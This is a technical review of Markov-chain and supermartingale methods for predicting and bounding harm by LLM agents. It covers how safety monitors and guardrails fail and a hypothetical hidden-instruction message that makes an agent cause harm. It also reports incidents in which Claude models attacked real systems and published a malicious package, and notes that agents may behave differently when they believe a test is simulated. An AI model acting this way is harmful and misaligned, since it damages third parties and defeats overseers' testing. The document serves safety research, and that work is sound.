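| Halt, 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Halt, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

The last column is calculated from the other two and isn't in the paper. An operator who refused tasks at random would lose about 1.5 completed tasks for each unsafe run avoided. Halting at the strictest threshold is only slightly better than that, though it prevents nearly all unsafe runs. Warning the agent loses far fewer completed tasks but leaves about one run in seven unsafe.

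With ProbGuard's warnings, the task completion rate was 47.7%, which is 80.4% of the rate without a monitor. Dantas and colleagues report the 80.4% as the completion rate itself.

Smoothing gives some probability to unsafe transitions that never occurred in the logs, and this added risk may explain some of the lost tasks. Suppose every run of a harmless task passes once through each of four states, and each state has three possible next states, one of them unsafe. After 30 harmless logged runs, the predicted risk at the start is still nearly 12%, so a monitor that requires at least a 0.9 probability of staying safe would halt the task immediately.

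### What the sample-size guarantee covers

The paper also calculates how many runs are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the chain's risk estimates are within 10 percentage points of the truth. The household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Driving would need an impractical number, so the researchers use a weaker guarantee that requires between 185 and 1,016. They acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for either guarantee and say they were testing whether the monitor is useful without one. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless list the guarantee among ProbGuard's strengths.

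The weaker guarantee covers only the risk from the start of a run. A chain fitted to complete runs reproduces the observed rate of violations, so the guarantee amounts to one about estimating that risk by counting the runs with violations. A monitor needs the risk from states in the middle of a run.

The stronger guarantee covers every state but can require an enormous number of runs. We find how many visits to a state it takes to estimate its transition probabilities to within 10 points, then multiply this by (1.1 × B)^2, where B is an upper limit on how much errors in the table can grow over a run. If a run can end in one step from every transient state, B is 1 divided by the smallest probability of doing so from any of those states.

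At each step in Normal, a run of the customer-service agent has a 2% chance of ending, so B is 50 and the multiplier is about 3,000. The probabilities for Error take about 200 visits to estimate, so the guarantee requires about 600,000 visits to Error, or about 120,000 runs at five visits per run. Estimating the risk from the start by counting harmful runs would take fewer than 80 runs, by the same kind of formula. For driving, where the car stays in the same state at more than 99.9% of steps, B is between 10 million and 100 million.

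Even with enough runs, the guarantee holds only if the agent is a Markov chain in the chosen states, the expert has correctly listed the possible moves, and the logged runs are typical of later ones. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states.

### Why intervening changes the process

Both monitors use chains fitted to runs without a monitor, so their forecasts describe what the agent would do if nobody intervened. This isn't a problem if the monitor halts the run, because it makes no forecasts after that. But if it issues a warning, the agent continues with a prompt that it never received in the logged runs, so later forecasts may be inaccurate.

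Suppose the operator of the customer-service agent warns the agent whenever its predicted risk is above 6%. The agent gets a warning in Error, where the risk is 7.5%, but not in Normal, where it is 5%. If the warnings double the repair rate, the true risk from Error falls to 4.6%. The monitor will still report 7.5%, because its table comes from runs from before the warnings.

Refitting the chain to recent runs creates a different problem. The new table correctly gives a risk of 4.6% from Error, which is below the threshold, so the monitor stops warning the agent. The risk then returns to 7.5%. The warnings resume after the next refit, and the forecast keeps switching between the two values.

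*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for medical risk scores, using influenza vaccination as an example. If high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, a model fitted to the following year's data may predict low risk, making vaccination seem unnecessary.

They show that repeated refitting can settle on one value or alternate between two values forever, depending on how strongly people respond to the forecast. Suppose the operator responds more strongly to higher forecasts, so that the true risk from Error is 7.5% minus half the forecast. Successive forecasts are then 7.5%, 3.75%, 5.6% and 4.7%, eventually settling at 5%. The forecasts would not settle if each extra point reduced the true risk by more than one point. The settled value can still mislead, because 5% is the risk with the operator's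 current response, and the risk without any response would be 7.5%.

Liley and colleagues discuss one remedy, a hold-out set of cases in which nobody acts on the score. For an agent that can do serious harm, the operator could run these cases in a simulated environment. The logs should also record every intervention, so that the operator can separate monitored from unmonitored steps.

### Accurate predictions can still do damage

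Interventions can also make an agent fail at tasks it would otherwise have completed. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without a small model that predicted failure. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

Given one example from a failed run and one from a successful run, the predictor assigned the higher risk to the one from the failed run about 94% of the time. But on questions that required combining several documents, undoing actions cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's unchanged.

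Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p × r - (1 - p) × d

This is positive only if p exceeds d/(r + d). In a simulated household where one model failed 89% of the time, a pilot test gave r = 12% and d = 56%. Intervening should then help if the failure rate is above 82%, and in the full test the best method did raise the success rate, by 2.8 percentage points.

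Most of the damage came from the interruptions themselves. One model answered 57% of the questions correctly without interruptions, 51% with them, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often but without using the predictions to choose when. Nearly all the spoiled runs had an interruption in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed.

When failures are rare, an intervention must spoil very few safe runs to be worthwhile, unless a failure is much worse than a lost task. If 5% of the customer-service agent's runs end in harm and the monitor prevents 80% of these, it breaks even when it spoils 4.2% of the safe runs, assuming a lost task is as bad as a data leak. If one leak is as bad as 20 lost tasks, it breaks even at 84%.

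Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a monitor. A pilot of that size can detect a large loss of completed tasks, but it is too small to measure how well the monitor prevents rare harm. If each run has a 5% risk of harm, 50 runs would contain two or three harmful ones on average, and none 8% of the time.

### Testing whether the forecast matters

A monitor with worthless predictions can still make an agent safer by obstructing its actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using language models to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. In one condition the agent could ask for a prediction and ignore it, and in another the software blocked any action predicted to be too risky.

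| Condition, for the model Qwen3.5-27B on office tasks | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Optional predictions | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| Blocking based on predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Blocking based on reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Blocking raised the safety score, but reversing the predictions raised it further, because the agent then completed very little. Replacing the predictions' explanations with irrelevant text gave a safety score 3.5 points higher than the real predictions did, but lowered completion by about 10 points. The real predictions were still useful, since they improved safety with almost no loss of completed work.

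The results varied between models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, blocking raised the safety score on office tasks from 72.5 to 78.3 and lowered the completion score from 89.8 to 85.2. On household tasks, blocking slightly reduced the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful. Predictions made several steps ahead also tended to miss more of the risky actions, even when overall accuracy stayed fairly stable.

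Checking every action also takes a lot of computation. Across the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens on office tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports an increase of 2.0 to 2.8 times for a system that checks actions against written policies. A lookup in a fitted chain takes far less computation, and SafetyDrift does it in less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

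Results from newer monitors need the same kind of comparison. *DreamGuard* (2026) estimates risk at several horizons and intervenes before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. A monitor that interrupted every run at its first step would usually intervene in time too, so the figure is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. *PrefixGuard* (2026) fixes its thresholds in advance and reports how early its warnings come, how many failures they catch and how many warnings are false.

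An operator could test a Markov chain monitor in a similar way by giving it forecasts from randomly chosen states while keeping the number of interventions the same. If the agent were just as safe and completed as many tasks, the chain would be adding nothing. A second comparison, with forecasts based only on the type of task, would show whether tracking the agent's state during the run helps.

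## Evidence on how learned agents depart from the Markov assumption

The statistical test that rejected the Markov assumption for SafetyDrift's chain showed that the agent's past mattered, but not how. Other studies give more detail. A few alter an agent's history and measure the effect, which can establish causation. Most only observe runs, so differences in task difficulty can look like effects of history.

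A Markov chain fitted to complete runs still matches their overall failure rate when the agent violates the Markov assumption, so its estimates are wrong mainly when an operator applies them to a run already under way, a longer run, or an agent in new circumstances. Most of the evidence concerns failed tasks rather than serious harm.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The clearest causal evidence comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50%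 until turn 69.

To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history lowered accuracy by itself. Their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Errors in the history also lowered the accuracy of models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect without them.

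The task is Markov because the new total depends only on the old total and the next word. The models' accuracy still depended on older turns. Hiding those turns improved accuracy, but hiding them only suits tasks that don't need the older information.

For an agent with this weakness, a small chain gives too low a risk after an error. Suppose the customer-service agent's chance of moving from Normal to Error doubles from 4% to 8% after its first repair, and stays there because the old mistake is still in its context. A chain fitted to complete runs then gets the risk right only at the start:

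| Situation | True risk of harm | Fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| In Error | 10% | 8.9% |
| In Normal after a repair | 8% | 6.7% |

If the operator estimated the error rate only from steps before the first repair, the chain would give 5% at the start, which is also too low.

Models that reason before they answer may not have this weakness. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. However, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that both reasoning and ordinary models were less likely to get a part of a long answer right if they had got more of the earlier parts wrong. Difficult questions could explain some of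 this pattern, because the models made these mistakes themselves. The mistakes were also in the same answer, whereas Sinha and colleagues put them in earlier turns.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that act as agents. After a tool call had failed, the model's highest-ranked next action was an exact copy of that call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the attempt. Deleting the failed call and trying again restores the context in which the agent made the mistake, so an agent that always picks its most likely action will repeat it. A chain that counted the restored run as Normal would put the chance of an error at the next step at 4%, when for such an agent it is 100%.

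Evidence from more realistic tasks is mostly observational. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of agents and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled the effect in their experiment. They had no runs with an altered history for comparison.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee called a tool "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs by other model families used it. The chance that the next call was non-canonical was about 18% after a canonical call and about 41% after a non-canonical one, a difference of 22.7 percentage points. This estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and adjusts for some runs being more prone to non-canonical calls throughout.

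Lee describes this as a causal mechanism, but no experiment forced the agents to make an off-path call. A difficult part of a task might need several unusual tools in a row, which would produce the same pattern. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could affect both its tool calls and its success. He calculates that restarting the third of runs that strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful ones, which he hasn't tested.

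The 22.7-point rise contradicts the independent-steps formula but is consistent with the Markov assumption. A chain with one state for on-path calls and another for off-path calls can represent the rise exactly. The rise was larger in runs that eventually failed (24.7 points) than in those that succeeded (20.7), but this difference isn't good evidence of longer memory, because selecting runs by how they ended can change the apparent transition probabilities even when the agent is a Markov chain.

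### Mistakes that stay hidden

The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied typically went wrong long before the visible failure. In 74 of them, the agents kept reusing faulty information. In 68, the log contained evidence against that information before the failure, but the agents acted on the evidence in only seven of those runs.

Claude labelled these runs, and the study has no figures for how often human reviewers would agree with its labels. For 88 of the runs, earlier researchers had marked the step with the decisive mistake. Claude placed the start of the trouble at the same step in 40 of them, earlier in 37 and later in 11. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often an early fault leads to failure.

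*Failure as a Process* has better labels and includes successes. Human reviewers checked 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on command-line tasks. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and half had made their decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had reached a point after which the reviewers saw no recovery, but the first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16.

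In one run, an agent building a website tried to move into the project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built the whole site in the wrong place. The output didn't reveal the problem until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

Lee found that successful and failed runs of the same task were about equally close to the canonical path for the first half of the run, which seems to contradict this early onset. But he compared only which tools the agents used, and this measure can miss an early error such as building a website in the wrong folder, because the agent may still use all the usual tools.

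Reviewers who know what happened can label such a run as Error from step 2. A live monitor will probably still class it as Normal, so it will look up the wrong row of the chain's table and underestimate the risk, even if the table is correct.

*Failure as a Process* also tested how well a language model could detect these failures from only the first part of a run. When the model classified a run as beyond recovery, it was correct 82% of the time. But it identified at most 28.8% of such runs, and it flagged fewer than one in ten failures while the run could still recover. Giving it the task's requirements helped it detect more failures, since an agent that ignores a requirement can otherwise appear to be working normally.

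### How long an error has lasted

In the customer-service chain, an error has the same 25% chance of repair at every step, however old it is. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how long real repairs take, using data on 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and desktop programs. Without help, the agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors in one group of tasks and 32.8% in a second group of only web tasks.

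In the first group, the median recovery took two steps but the longest took 78. A constant repair rate can't explain both figures. If the rate were constant and at least half of all recoveries took no more than two steps, an unfinished recovery would have at most about a 71% chance of remaining unfinished after the next step. The chance of seeing even one 78-step recovery among the 600 that the researchers timed would then be less than one in a million.

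The coding runs in *Failure as a Process* show a similar pattern. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. A chain with a single repair rate therefore tends to overestimate the risk just after an error and underestimate it when the agent has been stuck for a long time. Repair could become less likely over time because agents get worse at repairing an error the longer it lasts, or because the easy errors are repaired first. An operator can predict what happens next without knowing which explanation is right, but only the first implies that intervening earlier would make the repair easier.

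An agent might also learn from its earlier recoveries. Duan and colleagues looked at errors that followed a recovery in the same run. Agents recovered 76.0% of the time when the new error was of the same type as the earlier one, and 47.5% of the time when it was of a different type. If learning caused this difference, the chain would overestimate the risk from repeated errors.

However, the comparison includes only cases in which the agent had already recovered from the first error, so the same-type group contains more of the error types that agents recover from easily. After an earlier recovery, agents recovered from 56.8% of all later errors, only slightly above the 51.7% for all errors in the data. A repeated error also suggests that the agent didn't learn to avoid it after the first recovery.

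### Differences between tasks

Knowing which task an agent is attempting can be more informative than knowing what it has done so far. In Lee's data, about 24% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, 54% of the sets of three attempts by one model at one task would have included both successes and failures, but only 22.5% did.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) asked how much a run's early steps help predict failure beyond the task's difficulty. They used AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate scored up to 0.945 when they pooled the tasks. Within a single task it scored 0.5, the same as guessing,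 because it gave every attempt the same risk.

Monitors applied to the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. The researchers calculated that stopping runs early would save resources only if the score reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

These scores show that a chain which pools tasks can seem to predict failures well even if it can't predict which attempt at a given task will fail. It underestimates the risk for hard tasks and overestimates it for easy ones. For example, one agent solved one coding task in nine of ten attempts and a second task in only one of ten, so the average failure rate of 50% is wrong for both. The scores don't show that early events are unimportant. The agent in the wrong folder had already made its decisive error, but its log contained little that a monitor could use to predict failure.

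### Failure rates on longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, with length defined as the time a person would need. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* showed that a constant hazard per minute of human time fitted the 2025 data fairly well. Under a constant hazard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, whereas METR estimated that it reached that success rate on 15-minute tasks.

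Ord changed his mind in early 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

e^(-(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with length. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1, and falls if k < 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

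For an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour, these values give the following success rates:

| Length of task | Constant hazard | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If the true value of k is 0.6, an operator who assumes a constant hazard and matches it to the 50% horizon will underestimate failures on short tasks and overestimate them on long ones.

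The choice of curve matters even more for the 99% horizon, the task length at which only one attempt in 100 fails. For the same one-hour agent, this horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and three seconds under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR uses another curve, the log-logistic, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord reports that the log-logistic gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's, which would be about a minute here. He finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but says the data can't show which is right. Telling them apart would take a great many attempts at very short tasks, because failures on those tasks are rare under either curve.

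When METR added Claude Opus 4.5, Ord expected its shape value to be closer to people's, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. The estimated value was similar to those for other agents, which puzzled him. He warns that the figures for individual models are noisy.

Ord's title says hazard rates decline "as a task goes on", but METR's data only allows comparisons between tasks and doesn't record when each run went wrong. If tasks differ in difficulty per minute, the hazard can appear to fall with task length even if it is constant within each task. Ord had already pointed this out in a footnote to his original essay.

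*Failure as a Process* records when errors happened. In failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and an average of step 11.9. If the hazard were constant, a median of 7 would imply an average of at most 10.6. The observed average is higher, which suggests that the hazard falls modestly during runs, but the data combines 89 tasks and 21 systems, so differences between them could explain the gap.

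### Whether reliability falls faster than expected

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in *Beyond pass@1*. They reached the opposite conclusion from Ord, that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, but their averages don't support it.

They assume that medium tasks are equivalent to two short tasks and long tasks to four. If a model completes 76.3% of short tasks, it should then complete 0.763^2 of the medium ones and 0.763^4 of the long ones. Continuing the pattern to eight for very long tasks gives:

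| Time a person needs | Predicted success | Average observed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 58.2% | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 11.5% | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues base their claim on two models. Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of medium tasks, against a prediction of 28.6%, and Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks, against 33.0%. But eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted on long tasks, and all ten did on very long tasks. The medium tasks give the claim some support, since six models fell short of their predictions, one by only 0.2 percentage points. Even this support depends on treating a medium task as only twice as long as a short one, and the real ratio is probably larger.

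Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed rapid fall in reliability to confused agents making one error after another. But if errors cluster in this way and the average error rate stays the same, more runs have no errors, so reliability would fall more slowly.

The averages don't show that agents become safer as they work, either, because some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. From short to very long tasks, the average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. For tasks like these, extrapolating a constant hazard from short tasks would generally overestimate failures on long ones, though the error would be smaller for software work alone.

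### Memory that carries over

An agent that keeps notes between tasks doesn't start each one afresh. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested several kinds of memory with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The models didn't change, but their memories grew over ten rounds of practice. The researchers then measured success on new tasks.

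Memory could raise an agent's success rate or sharply lower it. On the household tasks, ExpeL, a method that stores general lessons from past attempts, raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B from 72.7% to 96.7% but lowered that of Llama-4-Scout from 29.3% to 7.2%. A separate comparison covered nine combinations of model and task type. In seven of them, agents that stored both records of past runs and general rules drawn from those records did worse than agents that stored only the records.

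An agent may relearn a false rule after the rule is deleted, because the rule influences what the agent does and the agent may then derive it again from the record of that run. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found associations between old and new rules that fit this explanation, but this evidence is observational. The differences in success are stronger evidence because the researchers chose which memory each agent used.

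A chain fitted to runs that start with an empty memory will underestimate the risk for an agent that has stored bad lessons and overestimate it for one that has learned useful ones. The formula for separate tasks, 1 - 0.95^k, can be too low or too high for the same reason.

Notes that an agent makes during a single task can also affect its performance. Khanal and colleagues ran ten models with and without a notepad whose contents appeared in the prompt at every turn. On long and very long tasks, the notepad lowered the average score of six models and made little difference to the other four. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers suggest that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space in the context. If an operator added such a notepad without refitting the chain, the chain's estimate of failure risk would probably be too low.

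### New models and new surroundings

Even an agent that is Markov has a new transition table when its developer replaces the underlying model. Duan and colleagues' data allows a comparison of two versions of Claude on nearly the same set of desktop tasks:

| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |

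A chain fitted to the older model would overstate the newer model's number of unrepaired errors by a factor of about three. The difference in repair rates was just as large on tasks where all three of the study's desktop models made errors, so it doesn't come only from the newer model facing easier tasks. An update can also make an agent worse at some tasks or able to do new kinds of damage, and the old chain would then understate the risk.

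The software around the model also affects how runs end. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of one agent team's 58 runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. They found this by searching the logs for text, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. A chain fitted to these logs would probably overstate the failure rate for an operator using the same agents without that filter.

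Technical limits can bias the logs in the other direction. In Khanal and colleagues' trial run, models on free accounts reached their daily limits after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. This inflated their success rates by up to 15%, so a chain fitted to those logs would have underestimated the risk of failure.

A change in environment can also allow a transition that could never have appeared in the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package on a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had given too little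 weight to signs that the systems were real.

In a properly isolated test, the same actions would have affected only simulated systems. A chain fitted to logs of such tests would have no transition from attacking a target to damaging a real company, so its estimated probability of that outcome would be zero. More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct this. The rule that n harmless runs bound the risk at about 3/n applies only if later runs happen under the same conditions, and here the internet connection had changed them.

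The incidents also show why an agent's beliefs about its surroundings may have to be part of its state. If an agent takes more risks because it thinks a test is simulated, a chain fitted to its attempted attacks will overestimate the rate for ordinary work in which it knows the systems are real. It will underestimate that rate if the agent is more careful when it suspects it is being tested. Test logs alone can't show which applies, because they contain no ordinary work for comparison.

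## Bounds that hold when the chain is uncertain or wrong

A fitted chain gives a single estimate of the risk, which can be wrong if the agent's past mistakes affect its next step or if the logs are too small. Some upper bounds hold however the agent's behaviour depends on the past, as long as a certain condition is true after every possible history, but it is hard to show that a learned agent meets this condition.

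### A limit on the hazard after every history

Suppose the chance of harm at the next step is at most e, whatever has happened so far. Let S_n be the chance that the agent gets through n steps without harm. Every harmless history of n steps has at least a 1 - e chance of staying harmless for one more. Averaging over these histories gives

S_(n+1) ≥ (1 - e) S_n

Since S_0 = 1, applying this N times gives S_N ≥ (1 - e)^N, and therefore

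chance of harm within N steps ≤ 1 - (1 - e)^N ≤ Ne

The last part holds because the middle expression is the risk for an agent whose hazard is always exactly e, and the sum of N such hazards is never less than that risk.

This bound is the independent-steps formula used as an upper limit. The proof doesn't assume independent steps, a Markov chain or a list of states. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gives the same bound for conversations. If each turn stays safe with probability at least β against any hostile user, all k turns stay safe with probability at least β^k.

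The bound can be very loose. The customer-service agent's hazard is zero in Normal and 1% in Error, so e has to be 1%. Over 50 steps, the bound is about 40%, while the true risk is 3.4%.

An average hazard measured in tests can't serve as e. Suppose one step in 10,000 follows a message with hidden instructions that always make the agent cause harm, and all other steps are safe. The average hazard in tests would be 0.0001, and using that as e would give a bound of 1% on the risk over 100 steps. But anyone who sends such a message on purpose makes harm certain, so the correct value of e is 1.

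More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they only measure the histories that occur during testing, and nobody can test all the others. Nobody can yet prove a limit from the model itself, either. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of agent safety and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for a whole task. In practice, a credible e has to come from something outside the model, such as software that withholds dangerous actions.

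### Scores that don't rise on average

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given the history, never exceeds its current value. Suppose we can give every history a score V that is never negative, is at least 1 once harm has occurred, and is a supermartingale. Then the chance that the agent ever causes harm is at most the starting score, V_0.

This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) applies to systems controlled by neural networks. The inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a level c by its expected starting value divided by c. The score is at least 1 when harm occurs, so we set c = 1.

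The inequality can be proved by freezing the score when it first reaches c. The frozen score still doesn't rise on average, so its expected value after n steps is at most its starting value. That expected value is also at least c times the chance of having reached c by step n, because the frozen score is at least c if it has reached c and at least zero otherwise. The chance of having reached c by step n is therefore at most the starting value divided by c. This holds for every n, and so for a run of any length.

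For a true Markov chain, the hitting probability h is the lowest possible score, since it has no drift at all. A higher score gives a weaker bound but leaves room for error. For the customer-service agent, we can choose 0.10 for Normal, 0.14 for Error, 0 for Done and 1 for Harm. The expected changes in one step are

from Normal: 0.04 × 0.04 - 0.02 × 0.10 = -0.0004

from Error: 0.01 × 0.86 - 0.25 × 0.04 - 0.04 × 0.14 = -0.007

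Neither is positive, so the risk from Normal is at most 10%. The same score gives this bound even if the chance of an error and the chance of harm from Error vary with the history in any pattern, as long as they never exceed 5% and 1.8%, respectively.

The score can also depend on the history. For the agent whose error rate doubles to 8% after its first repair, the score above would rise on average after a repair. A score that is 0.067 at the start, 0.10 in Error, and 0.08 in Normal after a repair has no drift and gives the correct risk of 6.7%.

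Control engineers call such a score a barrier certificate. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that its main advantage is bounding the risk without exhaustively calculating the exact value. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, describe a program that searches for certificates automatically, including ones that hold for a range of unknown parameters. The program was tested on random walks and needs a formula for how the system moves, which nobody has for a language model.

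### Allowing a small rise at each step

No score can start below 1 if harm is eventually certain, as it is for an agent in continuous service. For a limited number of steps, we can let the expected score rise by up to c per step, a relaxation that *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses. The bound becomes

chance of harm within N steps ≤ V_0 + cN

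The proof adds c(N - n) to the score V at step n. At each step, V rises by at most c on average and the added term falls by exactly c, so their sum is a supermartingale up to step N. The sum starts at V_0 + cN and is at least 1 when harm occurs, so by Ville's inequality the probability of harm within N steps is at most V_0 + cN.

For the customer-service agent in continuous service, we can set the score to 0 in Normal, 0.0294 in Error and 1 in Harm. The score then rises by an expected 0.00118 per step from either working state, so the risk over 100 steps from Normal is at most 11.8%, close to the exact risk of 10.8%. If we instead set the score to 0 everywhere except at Harm, c is the largest hazard and the bound is Ne again.

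### Checking a score against experience

Checking a score for the customer-service table takes two short sums. Checking one for a learned agent requires showing that the score doesn't rise on average, whatever the history. A clear average rise in some group of logged steps is enough to reject the score, but logs can't confirm it for histories they don't contain.

A supermartingale can also help test an agent while it is in use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses one to check a language model's error rate continuously. An operator could use the same method to test whether the customer-service agent's risk is below 1% per run. The score starts at 1, and after each run the operator multiplies it by

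1 - λ(x - 0.01)

where x is 1 if the run ended in harm and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1/0.99 chosen before the run. If the risk is at least 1% in every run, given all earlier runs, this score is a supermartingale. It then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

With the largest λ, the score reaches 20 after 299 harmless runs, the same number as in the direct test, but one harmful run reduces it to zero permanently. With half that λ, the score needs 595 harmless runs to reach 20, and a harmful run only halves it. The operator can check the score after every run and stop as soon as it reaches 20. A score of 20 would be good evidence that the risk was below 1% on at least one run, but the risk could still be far higher after some histories, or rise later.

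### Intervals in place of exact probabilities

If we don't know the exact transition probabilities, we can give each one an interval and solve for the worst case. Suppose that from Error, the customer-service agent has a chance of repair between 0.125 and 0.25, a chance of moving to Harm between 0.005 and 0.02, and a chance of moving to Done of 0.04. The row for Normal stays the same.

| Row for Error | Normal | Error | Done | Harm | h(Normal) |
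|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.25 | 0.705 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 2.6% |
| Original table | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 5.0% |
| Worst case | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 13.1% |

The worst-case risk u satisfies the first-step equations with a maximum added:

u(x) = highest value, over all permitted rows for x, of the sum over y of P(x,y) u(y)

with u(Harm) = 1 and u(Done) = 0. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, proved that u is the smallest non-negative solution, as h is for an ordinary chain.

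*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, describes an easy way to find the worst row once we have ranked the next states by risk. We give every next state its lowest permitted probability, then assign the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, raising each to its highest permitted value before moving to the next. From Error, the order is Harm, Error, Normal, Done.

The ranking depends on u, which we don't know yet. *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues, 2025) solves this by alternating between choosing rows and solving for u. Starting from the original risks of 5% and 7.5%, we choose the worst row for Error and solve the equations again, which gives 13.1% from Normal and 19.7% from Error. The ranking hasn't changed, so we can stop.

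### Fixed or changing probabilities

Krak, T'Joens and De Bock proved that the highest chance of ever reaching harm is the same whether the agent has one unknown probability table that never changes or has probabilities that can change at every step, depending on everything that has happened. The second case includes agents that violate the Markov assumption. The result requires that we can choose each row of the table independently of the others. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017) proved the equivalent result for interval chains in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*.

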